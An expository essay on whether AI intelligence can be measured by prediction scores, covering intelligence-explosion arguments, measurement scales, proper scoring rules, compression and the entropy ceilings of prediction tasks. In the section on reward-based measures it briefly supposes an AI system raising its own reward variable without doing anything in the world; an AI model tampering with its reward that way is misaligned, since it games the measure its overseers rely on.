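# Measuring intelligence by prediction: units, ceilings and what a benchmark score can stand for

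## Why would anyone measure intelligence by prediction?

A takeoff model describes mathematically how fast AI capability grows once AI systems contribute to AI research. These models treat capability, or "intelligence", as a quantity that rises over time, but they seldom define a single unit for it. One proposal, drawn from forecasting, is to have every system assign probabilities to what comes next in the same task, score those probabilities against what then happens, and use the score as the measure of intelligence. This is attractive because anyone can check a forecast, but there are difficulties, mostly about what the score means.

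### The missing vertical axis

The demand for such a number began with an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. No one did, but people still make his argument.

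A series of machines can keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion, because the improvements can shrink so quickly that no machine is ever much better than the first. To tell whether an explosion would happen, we need to know how large each improvement is and how long it takes, not just that each machine is better than the last.

In an earlier sketch, Good (1962) had little to go on for measuring intelligence. He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. The engineers teach the baby Newton how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine, at which point science develops explosively. The three machines form a ranking, but the only quantity in the passage is their cost.

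Later writers went from ranking intelligence to describing its growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky started from Good's paragraph and asked about growth rates, specifically what a mind gains by reinvesting its thinking in better thinking. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is more explicit about what such a question presupposes. On his account, a singularity hypothesis has to specify a quantity, claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claim that this growth will bring about a break in human history. He also distinguishes relative growth, in which going from 1 to 2 units of intelligence is equivalent to going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, in which it is equivalent to going from 2 to 3. An exponential curve accelerates only in the absolute sense, because its percentage growth rate is constant.

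The "units" in those sentences are placeholders, and Thorstad raises this as an objection to his opponents. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become some 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad argues that anyone who defends that figure must explain which notion of intelligence makes it true, and then show that intelligence in this sense has the effects the explosion argument relies on, such as a proportional gain in the ability to design AI.

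His own evidence has the same problem. He expects slow growth partly because a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power came with only linear gains in measures such as Elo, the rating system for chess and Go players. But in the standard Elo formula, every 400 points of advantage multiply a player's odds by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly has exponentially rising odds against a fixed opponent. Whether the same games show slow progress depends on whether points or odds are the true measure of playing strength, and playing more games can't settle that.

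A model still faces the problem if all its acceleration comes from timing. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the slope of the curve as "rise over run" and shows that the curve can become vertical within a finite time even if each generation of AI adds only a fixed improvement, provided the time between generations shrinks towards zero. This is a real result about the run, but it still needs a rise, and a *fixed* improvement means that the step from the fifth generation to the sixth is as large as the step from the first to the second.

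AI progress can also be measured in years. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (GovAI, September 2026), by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others, describes an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Years are a sensible unit for a warning to policymakers because everyone knows what a year is. But to recognise that a laboratory has just made three years of progress in four months, somebody must be able to tell how far apart two systems are, which the calendar can't show.

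### What makes a prediction task well specified

Suppose two forecasters are asked whether it will rain tomorrow. They could argue at length about who gave the better answer, but they won't if they agree on four things beforehand.

Each forecaster sees the same readings of pressure, humidity and wind from one weather station, up to six in the evening, and states a probability that the station's gauge will collect at least 0.2 millimetres of rain from midnight to midnight. A fixed scoring rule turns that probability and the actual outcome into a number. The usual rule is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. All forecasters have the same limits on data and computing, say ten years of past records and one hour on a particular machine. The test is repeated for several hundred days, because a forecaster who said 30 percent on a day when it rained may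 have been right to say so.

Each condition stops a forecaster from scoring higher without forecasting better. Without the limit on computing, a richer forecaster could buy more of it, and the score would measure the budget. Without a fixed set of outcomes, a forecast like "showers possible" could never be wrong. The condition on inputs also involves a decision about what counts as intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect two minds to converge on the same predictions as they improve, but only if both start from the same information. The computer scientist David Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, considers a room that contains a person, a dog and a small robot with only distance sensors. When a ball bounces across the room, the person and the dog can follow its path, but to the robot it keeps appearing and vanishing, which makes it very hard to predict.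 Gamez accepts that the better-equipped systems will be measured as more intelligent. Someone who fixes the inputs has chosen instead to compare what each system makes of the same evidence.

By contrast, the task "do good science" has no agreed starting materials and no list of possible results. Someone has to judge the product, and two panels of judges may disagree, or one panel may change its mind ten years later when the finding fails to replicate. If the system under test is a better scientist than its judges, they may not be able to tell. Yet Good's argument is about good science, or at least good AI research, and the forecasting task is easy to score because it leaves out most of what that work involves.

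### The case for prediction

Gamez makes the boldest claim. He hypothesizes that prediction is the most important component of intelligence, natural or artificial, so an accurate measure of how well a system predicts would be an accurate measure of its intelligence. He argues for this largely by criticizing the alternatives.

Human intelligence tests score people relative to a population, with the average set to 100 and each standard deviation above or below it counting for 15 points. Pigeons cannot take these tests, and adding navigation tasks for pigeons and other tasks for bees would soon make the battery ad hoc, with each species doing well on the part written for it. By contrast, programmers could easily write software that outscores people on an IQ test, and once several systems have completely solved a task that people find hard, the task no longer ranks them. Go might one day be as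 easy for machines as noughts and crosses is for adults. A prediction score needs no human population to calibrate it, and it applies to anything that produces readable predictions about what comes next.

Not every system gives its predictions "in some readable form". A dog, for example, doesn't output probabilities as a weather model does. Gamez admits that for brains, and even for computers, an observer first has to decide which internal states to treat as predictions and which to ignore. Language models and human forecasters are easier to measure because both can simply state a number.

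Gamez also criticises measures that score an agent by the goals it reaches or the rewards it collects. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known of these in 2007, which sums an agent's rewards over all possible environments, with an adjustment for complexity. Gamez objects that rewards depend on physical ability as well as understanding. If two agents work out the same good plan for moving a heavy rock fifty metres, but only one is strong enough to carry it out, a reward measure would rate the stronger agent as more intelligent. An AI system might also raise its own reward variable without doing anything in the world. Measuring prediction separates an agent's understanding from its goals and physical strength.

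The argument for measuring intelligence by prediction is that planning depends on expecting consequences. An agent that knew what would happen under every possible course of action could pick the one most likely to achieve its goal. Gamez also appeals to theories that the brain's main function is to predict its surroundings, although he concedes that there is little evidence for them. His hypothesis is still unproven, and he tried his scoring algorithm only on a simple simulated agent exploring mazes.

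Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a weaker claim in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define intelligence by the work it does, much as one might define an engine as anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion. That work consists of prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is bringing about one outcome rather than others. Systems that have little in common with a brain internally can do one or the other. The stock market predicts in a narrow domain, since today's share prices are a decent guide to tomorrow's, and the chess program Stockfish steers when it drives a game towards checkmate.

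They treat prediction and steering differently because steering has a free parameter, the destination. Two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war want opposite outcomes, whereas two excellent forecasters looking at the same sky will make much the same forecast. They connect this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which, roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, a rule for trading outcomes off against one another. The beliefs can be graded for accuracy, but there is no comparable way to grade the utility function.

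This is a good reason to prefer prediction as a measure, but a limited one. Steering can also be measured once someone specifies the goal, as with Stockfish's chess rating. The supplement also acknowledges that some steering skill is general, since you can teach a person to drive without knowing where they want to go. Prediction can also require steering. To predict the physical world, someone may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change course. A task with fixed inputs doesn't allow this, so it tests only how well a forecaster can predict without gathering more information.

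The argument from planning also has a gap. Perfect foresight would make a perfect planner only if the planner could evaluate every possible action, and real planners consider only a handful. Someone who knows which of two bridge designs will collapse may still be unable to come up with a third. AI research needs people or systems that think of things to try, and a high forecasting score is at best indirect evidence of that ability.

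### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Even if we accept the prediction score, we still need to know what we can legitimately do with the numbers. The psychologist S. S. Stevens addressed this question in general form in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), after a British committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone can measure a sensation. He classified scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing what they represent.

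On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Someone with no thermometer could label cold days 1, mild days 2 and hot days 3, but the labels 1, 2 and 50 would work just as well. Stevens's standard example is the hardness of minerals.

On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86. The ratios change, however, because each scale sets its zero by convention. Twenty is twice 10, but 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so it makes no sense to call a day at 20 degrees Celsius twice as warm as a day at 10.

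A ratio scale has a zero that is not arbitrary. The Kelvin scale, for example, starts at absolute zero. On it, a 10°C day is about 283 and a 20°C day about 293, so the second is about 3.5 percent warmer. The only permissible change to a ratio scale is multiplying every number by the same constant, as in converting inches to feet.

| Scale | Temperature example | What one may compare |
|---|---|---|
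| Ordinal | cold, mild, hot | order |
| Interval | Celsius, Fahrenheit | order and differences |
| Ratio | Kelvin | order, differences and ratios |

Thorstad's two senses of growth require different scales. We need an interval scale to say that intelligence grew by more this year than last year, because that compares differences, and a ratio scale to say that it doubled or grew by 20 percent. An ordinal scale supports neither claim. Suppose four successive AI systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4, which looks like steady growth. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, the systems could equally well be scored 2, 4, 8 and 16, which looks like accelerating growth, or 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which looks like slowing growth.

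Stevens thought that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and that nobody needs to define zero intelligence. Such scales are adequate for ranking people, but a takeoff model that multiplies intelligence by a growth rate requires a scale with equal units and a true zero.

A prediction score such as log loss has a fixed unit and a natural zero. The unit is the bit if the logarithm is to base 2, and a loss of zero means the forecaster always gave probability one to what happened. It is much less clear that ability has a fixed unit or a natural zero. A novice who starts to look at the barometer may cut the loss on the rain task by a tenth of a bit in an afternoon. Cutting it by another tenth may take a theory of the atmosphere, and calling the two gains equal amounts of ability is a substantive assumption.

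No forecaster can bring the loss on the rain task down to zero, because the evening's readings do not determine the next day's weather. There is therefore a best achievable score, and near it a large difference in ability might change the loss by only a few thousandths of a bit. If so, the curve would flatten even if the machines were still improving.

Measuring intelligence by prediction still requires someone to choose what the system should predict. A system could forecast the weather superbly and be of no use in an AI laboratory. Gamez acknowledges that any score is relative to the environments in which the system has been tested, and that testing it in a new environment can always change the score.

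## How is a probabilistic prediction scored, and what is the best possible score?

The best possible score is easier to work out for a bent coin than for rain, because nobody knows the true probability that it will rain tomorrow. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, each toss is independent, and a forecaster has to state a probability of heads before every toss. Because we have fixed the true probability, we can calculate what a perfect forecaster would score and how much worse any other forecaster would do.

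### One step of Bayesian updating

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know the coin's bias. She considers only two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it lands heads 70 percent of the time, and gives each a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are her prior. Her probability of heads on the first toss is the average of the probabilities under the two hypotheses, weighted by her prior: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6.

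The coin lands heads. Following Bayes' theorem, she multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of heads under that hypothesis, then divides by 0.6, her own probability of heads, so that the results add up to one. The 70 percent hypothesis rises to 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.6 = 0.583 and the fair-coin hypothesis falls to 0.417. Her forecast for the second toss is then 0.583 × 0.7 + 0.417 × 0.5 = 0.617.

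Each toss changes her odds only slightly, but the changes multiply. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, she would favour the 70 percent hypothesis by more than 3,700 to 1.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Under log loss, the rule from the rain task, a forecast of 0.7 for heads receives a penalty of −log₂ 0.7 = 0.515 bits if the coin lands heads and −log₂ 0.3 = 1.737 bits if it lands tails. The rule goes back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good.

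The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of heads and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. A forecast of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.09 if the coin lands heads and 0.49 if it lands tails. (Some authors add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.) Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade a forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him as the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs.

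A scoring rule can easily reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to what happened, so that a forecast of 0.7 for heads scores 0.7 if the coin lands heads and 0.3 if it lands tails. If she believes the probability of heads is 0.7, she expects to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting it, but 0.7 by claiming that heads is certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this "linear score" has intuitive appeal but is not proper.

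A scoring rule is proper if no forecaster can expect a better score by reporting anything other than her true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Both log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper, and for a coin the proofs are short. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster believes and *f* the one that she states. Her expected Brier score is

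*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on her forecast *f*, and the squared term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so she gets her best expected score only by reporting her true belief, *p*.

Her expected log loss is −*p* log *f* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*). Its slope with respect to *f* is proportional to (*f* − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *f*)), which is negative when *f* is below *p* and positive when *f* is above it. The expected loss therefore falls until *f* reaches *p* and then rises.

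For the bent coin, the two rules give these averages per toss:

| Forecast of heads | Expected log loss (bits) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.210 |
| 0.89 | 1.073 | 0.246 |
| 0.9 | 1.103 | 0.250 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.300 |

The last row shows the best-known difference between the rules. If a forecaster declares heads certain, her Brier score is at most 1 per toss, but a single tail makes her log loss infinite, and her average log loss stays infinite however good her later forecasts are.

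### Entropy plus divergence

The best expected log loss on this coin is 0.881 bits a toss. Anything above that comes from the forecaster's own error, and a line of algebra shows this for any number of outcomes. Write *pᵢ* for the true probability of outcome *i* and *fᵢ* for the forecast. Because 1/*fᵢ* is the same as (1/*pᵢ*) × (*pᵢ*/*fᵢ*), its logarithm splits in two, and the expected log loss becomes

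Σ *pᵢ* log(1/*fᵢ*) = Σ *pᵢ* log(1/*pᵢ*) + Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*fᵢ*).

The first sum on the right is the Shannon entropy of the source. It doesn't depend on the forecast, so it is the irreducible loss of the task. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the forecast, which is the forecaster's excess loss. It can't be negative. For every positive number *x*, ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, so Σ *pᵢ* ln(*fᵢ*/*pᵢ*) is at most Σ (*fᵢ* − *pᵢ*), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Equality requires every *fᵢ* to match its *pᵢ*, so log loss is strictly proper for predicting die rolls and words as well as coin flips.

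On the bent coin, the excess loss is 0.119 bits for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.222 bits for a forecast of 0.9. The Brier score also splits into two parts, an irreducible 0.21 and the squared difference between the forecast and the coin's true probability. Waghmare and Ziegel associate every proper scoring rule with an entropy, which is the irreducible part, and a divergence, which is the excess.

A raw score mixes the two parts. Someone who averages 0.95 bits a toss on the bent coin has a lower score than someone who averages 1 bit on a fair coin, but only the second person is forecasting as well as possible. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only if the forecasters faced exactly the same situations, since the weather is harder to predict in some places and seasons than in others.

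Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores. A skill score is the forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast, such as the historical average for that date, divided by the improvement an ideal forecast would bring. Skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper, though for the Brier score the gain from gaming them becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. Subtracting the entropy would be cleaner, but nobody knows its exact value for real tasks.

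### Why two proper rules can disagree

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 0.89 has a better Brier score than one who always says 0.5 (0.246 against 0.25), but a worse log loss (1.073 bits against 1). These are long-run averages, so more tosses won't resolve the disagreement. Both scoring rules are proper, which guarantees that a forecaster who states the true probability comes first under either rule, but not that the rules rank other forecasters in the same order.

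*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) shows that, for events with two outcomes, log loss favors the more cautious of two forecasts that are equally far from the true probability. If the true probability is 0.7, for example, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, but 0.5 has the lower expected log loss. An overconfident forecast can therefore be somewhat closer to the truth than a cautious one and still have a higher expected log loss. In this example, every forecast between about 0.858 and 0.9 is closer to the truth than 0.5 but has a higher expected log loss.

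Imaginary bets show why the Brier score and log loss rank the two forecasters differently. Suppose a stall sells tickets that pay £1 if the coin lands heads, at every price from nothing to £1, and each forecaster buys whenever the price is below her stated probability. The one who says 0.5 passes up tickets priced between 50p and 70p, although they are worth 70p. The one who says 0.89 overpays for tickets priced between 70p and 89p. If all prices count equally, her losses are slightly smaller because they cover a narrower range, so she gets the better Brier score. Log loss weights each price *c* by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so mistakes at extreme prices count more. A ticket at 89p then counts for about two and a half times as much as one at 60p, which is enough to give her the worse score.

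Gneiting and Raftery trace the general version to the statistician Mark Schervish, who showed that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighting of such decisions. Choosing a scoring rule therefore partly means choosing which decisions matter. Waghmare and Ziegel consider this unavoidable and advise choosing the rule to suit the application.

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, thinks that log loss should always be among the rules used. In his example, two forecasters predict a quantity that follows a bell curve. One forecaster's curve is too wide by some factor, and the other's is too narrow by the same factor. Log loss ranks the wide forecast first, the continuous ranked probability score that meteorologists often use ranks the narrow one first, and the spherical score ranks them equally. Du prefers log loss because, for continuous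 quantities, it is the only smooth proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome. Under the continuous ranked probability score, a forecast with two separate humps gets its best possible result if the outcome falls in the gap between them, where the forecaster said it could not fall.

Log loss is also consistent with Bayesian updating. Over 100 tosses with 70 heads, the total log loss is 100 bits for the fair-coin hypothesis and 88.13 bits for the 70 percent hypothesis. The difference of 11.87 bits is the base-2 logarithm of the 3,700-to-1 odds that our forecaster reached earlier.

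There is a reasonable case for giving credit for near misses, which log loss does not do. If the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, a forecaster who expected 20 has done better than one who expected 5, and atmospheric scientists have proposed scoring rules that reflect this. The disagreement complicates any proposal to measure intelligence by prediction. A scale should at least rank systems, but the ranking of two imperfect systems may depend on which proper rule we choose.

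### What learning costs

A Bayesian who doesn't know the bias has to pay for her ignorance, but there is a limit to the bill. The probability that she gives to a whole sequence of tosses is a weighted sum, with one term for each hypothesis. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. So if some hypothesis has prior weight *w*,

her probability for the sequence ≥ *w* × the hypothesis's probability for the sequence.

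The probability of a sequence is the product of the forecasts for the successive tosses, so minus its logarithm is the total log loss. Taking logarithms gives

her total loss ≤ the hypothesis's total loss + log₂(1/*w*).

Marcus Hutter derives the convergence results in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* from this inequality, which holds for every sequence, whatever its length. Starting with two hypotheses at one half each adds at most one bit to our forecaster's total loss. Starting with a thousand equally weighted hypotheses would add at most ten bits, which is 0.1 bits a toss over 100 tosses and 0.001 over 10,000.

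The guarantee depends on how good the best hypothesis on her list is. If she considers only biases of 0.5 and 0.9, she will gradually settle on 0.5, which has the lower log loss, but her loss will always remain 0.119 bits per toss higher than necessary.

She can avoid that by treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. No single bias then has a positive prior weight, so the inequality no longer helps, but we can calculate the extra loss directly. After *n* tosses with *h* heads, her forecast for heads is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so she says 1/2 before the first toss and 2/3 after one head. The probability she gives to any particular sequence of 100 tosses with *k* heads is the product of the probabilities she gave to each outcome, which is 1/(101 × C(100, *k*)), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to arrange *k* heads among 100 tosses. With 70 heads, her total loss is 91.26 bits. Someone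 who knew the bias and said 0.7 throughout would lose 88.13 bits, so having to learn the bias added 3.13 bits to her loss.

Averaged over all the runs the coin might produce, the learner trails the forecaster who knows the bias by a smaller margin, about 2.42 bits, because the share of heads sometimes strays from 70 percent and her forecasts follow it. In a run with 80 heads, she beats that forecaster by 0.39 bits. A proper score ensures only that the true probabilities have the best expected score, and over as few as 100 tosses a forecaster who doesn't know the bias can still come out ahead by luck.

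The learner's average excess loss rises to 4.06 bits over 1,000 tosses and 5.72 over 10,000, or about 1.66 bits for every tenfold increase. Hutter's intuitive explanation is that over *n* observations, a learner only needs to estimate the bias to within about 1/√*n*, and the number of digits this takes grows with the logarithm of *n*. Per toss, the excess loss falls from 0.024 bits to 0.004 and then to 0.0006, so a good learner soon predicts almost as well as someone who knew the bias from the start.

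### Prediction as compression

The bits in these calculations are the same bits that measure file size. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the results of 100 tosses to a receiver who has the same forecasts. They both divide the line from 0 to 1, giving heads the first 0.7 and tails the remaining 0.3, then divide each part in the same proportions for the next toss. Two heads correspond to the stretch from 0 to 0.49, and heads followed by tails to the stretch from 0.49 to 0.7. After 100 tosses, every possible sequence has its own stretch, whose width is the probability the forecasts gave that sequence. The sender transmits a binary fraction that identifies the stretch for the actual results. For a stretch of width *W*, this takes about log₂(1/*W*) binary digits, and log₂(1/*W*) is exactly the total log loss.

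The method, arithmetic coding, wastes few bits. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, bound the length of the message by the log loss plus 2 bits, so its average length is at most the entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus 2 bits. With a forecast of 0.7, a run with 70 heads takes at most 90 bits. With a forecast of 0.9, the same run takes at least 110 bits, which is more than listing the results one by one would take. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have an average length below the entropy, which is also the lowest possible average log loss.

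Developers train language models to minimise log loss on the next token, which is a word or part of one. Delétang and colleagues note in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that this amounts to training them for maximum compression. The benchmark *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) reports a model's ideal code length for a document as a percentage of the document's original size. This percentage excludes the space needed to store the model, so a model that had memorised the test documents would seem to compress them to almost nothing. The score therefore measures prediction only if the text is new to the model.

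Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder. In principle, we can assign a probability of 2 to the power −*L* to an outcome whose codeword is *L* bits long, so that short codes correspond to good forecasts. But a compressor can read a whole file before it writes anything, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to each symbol before seeing it. Suppose a file contains a long string of digits that a cipher generated from a short key, followed by the key itself. A compressor can read the key at the end and store only that. A predictor without the time to crack the cipher can't distinguish the digits from tosses of a fair coin, and it has already been scored on them by the time it reaches the key.

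Mazor and colleagues prove that this gap is general if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and cryptographers widely believe they exist. Under this assumption, for some sources an efficient compressor reaches the entropy exactly, while every efficient predictor has an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the length of the data. Predicting and compressing are the same task for an agent with unlimited time, but for other agents the equivalence holds only for compressors that preserve order, meaning that the compressed files sort in the same order as the originals. Arithmetic coding is one such compressor, and each of them can be matched by an efficient predictor with no greater excess loss.

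### Solomonoff induction

Since extra hypotheses worsen the score so little, a forecaster might include every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a mixture in 1964. In the version Hutter recommends, each hypothesis has a weight of 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This gives every computable hypothesis some initial weight, with more for simpler ones.

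The inequality from the last calculation applies here too, with log₂(1/*w*) now equal to *K*. If a program of 1,000 bits describes the process behind the data, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more, over all time, than someone who had the program from the start. If the process involves no chance, as with the digits of π, Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* bounds the sum of the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong digits. For a 1,000-bit program, that sum is at most 693 over the infinite sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter stress in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that this assumes very little, since the forecasts converge on the truth with probability one for any computable source.

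The length of a program, and therefore *K*, depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes *K* by at most the length of a translator between them. That difference matters little for a long sequence but can outweigh the evidence in a short one.

The more serious problem is that no program can compute Solomonoff's forecasts. Suppose one could. Another program could then run this predictor and always output whichever binary digit it rates as less likely. Because a program produces this sequence, the predictor's total loss on it would have to stay below some fixed number of bits. But the predictor never gives the digit that actually comes next a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit on every digit and its total loss grows without limit, which is a contradiction.

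In practice, the halting problem prevents us from adding up the weights exactly. We would need to know which programs will eventually print another symbol, and no general method can distinguish a slow program from one that never will. Running more programs for longer improves the approximation, but we can't know how far off it still is. The argument with the contrary digits also applies to any predictor that someone could build. For each one, there is a computable sequence on which it does no better than guessing, although another program predicts that sequence perfectly.

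### Optimal given what?

The best possible score therefore depends on what we allow the predictor to have. This makes little difference for the coin, but it makes a large difference for a stream of a million binary digits that a secure cipher has generated from a random 128-bit key, this time without the key at the end.

| What the predictor has | Bent coin, 100 tosses | Cipher stream, a million digits |
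|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 88.1 bits | 0 bits |
| A prior and the data so far | 90.5 bits | at most 128 bits |
| A prior, the data and limited computing | 90.5 bits | about a million bits |

Someone who knows the true probabilities has no excess loss. Her expected loss on the coin is still the coin's entropy, but her loss on the cipher stream is zero, because knowing the true probabilities there means knowing the key.

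The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest expected loss given a prior and the available information. On the coin, with the uniform prior, learning the bias adds an average of 2.4 bits to its loss. On the cipher stream, it starts with all 2¹²⁸ keys equally likely and discards those that don't fit, so by the mixture bound its total loss is at most 128 bits. It is optimal only relative to its prior. A forecaster who initially suspected a bias near 0.7 would do better on this coin and worse on most others. Hutter shows that no other predictor can do at least as well as the mixture in every environment on its list and strictly better in one, but the same is true of a mixture with different weights.

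Limited computing power doesn't affect the best achievable score on the coin, because (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) is easy to calculate. It makes the best achievable score on the cipher stream much worse, because checking 2¹²⁸ keys is far beyond any computer and, if the cipher is secure, no feasible shortcut does noticeably better than predicting 0.5 each time. Every predictor that anyone could run therefore loses about a million bits, even though the data contain all the information needed to predict the rest of the stream.

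This last standard, the best score within a computing budget, is the hardest to state precisely, because for any particular key there is a short, fast program that contains the key and predicts the stream perfectly. To rule out such programs, we have to require that someone picks the key after the programmers have finished.

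## What sets the ceiling on a prediction task?

We could calculate the ceilings for the coin and the cipher stream because we invented both tasks. People have to estimate the ceilings for English and the weather, mostly from the scores of forecasters who haven't reached them. A ceiling can come from chance in the source, chaos, the existence of a perfect answer, or mistakes in the answer key. It helps to know which, because some ceilings can be raised. Better instruments improve the best possible forecast of the weather but not of a coin toss, and an examiner can correct a faulty key.

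### Chance in the source

Around 1950, Claude Shannon estimated the irreducible loss of printed English by having people predict text. A subject saw the start of a passage and guessed the next character, out of 26 letters and a space, until he got it right. He could consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* reproduces the results for one typical subject over 100 characters. That subject got 80 on the first guess and 7 on the second, and the other 13 took between 4 and 14 guesses.

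An identical twin who always guessed the same characters in the same order as the subject could reconstruct the whole text from the number of guesses each character took, so the text can't contain more information than those numbers do. If we treat each number as an independent draw from the subject's results, their entropy is 1.242 bits per character, which is an upper bound for the text. The lower bound, 0.648 bits, assumes the lowest-entropy case that fits the same guesses, in which some characters were certain, some were one of two equally likely letters, and so on. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, give Shannon's bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Someone who gave all 27 characters the same probability would lose 4.75 bits on each.

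More guessing would not close the gap between the bounds. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, point out that neither bound converges on the true entropy except in degenerate cases. They asked their subjects to bet instead. A subject divides her capital among the 27 characters, and the casino pays 27 times whatever she placed on the right one. If she always has half her capital on the right character, it grows by a factor of 13.5 each time, and the entropy estimate is one bit. In general, the estimate is log₂ 27 minus the average growth per character in log₂ of her capital, which equals the average log loss of her bets. According to Teahan and Cleary, this method gave an upper bound of 1.25 bits on the text Shannon had used.

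The score of 1.25 bits is only an upper bound because it includes the bettors' excess loss. The best possible score is no higher than that, but we can't tell from this result how much lower it is.

The entropy of English here is the uncertainty that remains once the preceding text is known. Calling it chance is a little odd, since writers don't pick their words at random. A reader who has seen the author's notes could predict the text better than Shannon's subjects, and so might one who has read the previous three chapters.

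Language models offer another way to estimate the ceiling. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the equation

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* the number of tokens it was trained on. The last two terms shrink towards zero as the model and its training data grow, so the constant *E* estimates the irreducible loss. Their value was 1.69 in units of natural logarithms, or 2.44 bits per token. If a token averages about four characters, that is roughly 0.6 bits per character, close to Shannon's lower bound, although the texts and alphabets differ.

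Later fits gave different values for the irreducible loss. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and got 1.82 nats per token, or 2.62 bits. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) fitted a similar equation to another collection of web text and got 1.87 nats. The choice of constants affects estimates of how much a model can still improve. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the equation gives a loss 0.36 bits per token above the irreducible loss with the original constants, and 0.23 bits above it with the replication's constants. The first estimate leaves over 50% more room for improvement than the second, although both rest on essentially the same training runs.

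The constant is also an extrapolation to infinite size. A curve of a different shape could fit the data from existing models about as well and level off at a different value.

### Chaos

A task can have a ceiling even if its source involves no chance. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, two states that differ by less than any thermometer can detect will eventually produce quite different weather.

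Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless when the error is 64 times its initial size. Since 64 is six doublings, the forecast is useful for twelve days. Halving the initial error adds two days, and cutting it to about a thousandth adds twenty. There is no absolute limit here, but each extra day is harder to gain than the last.

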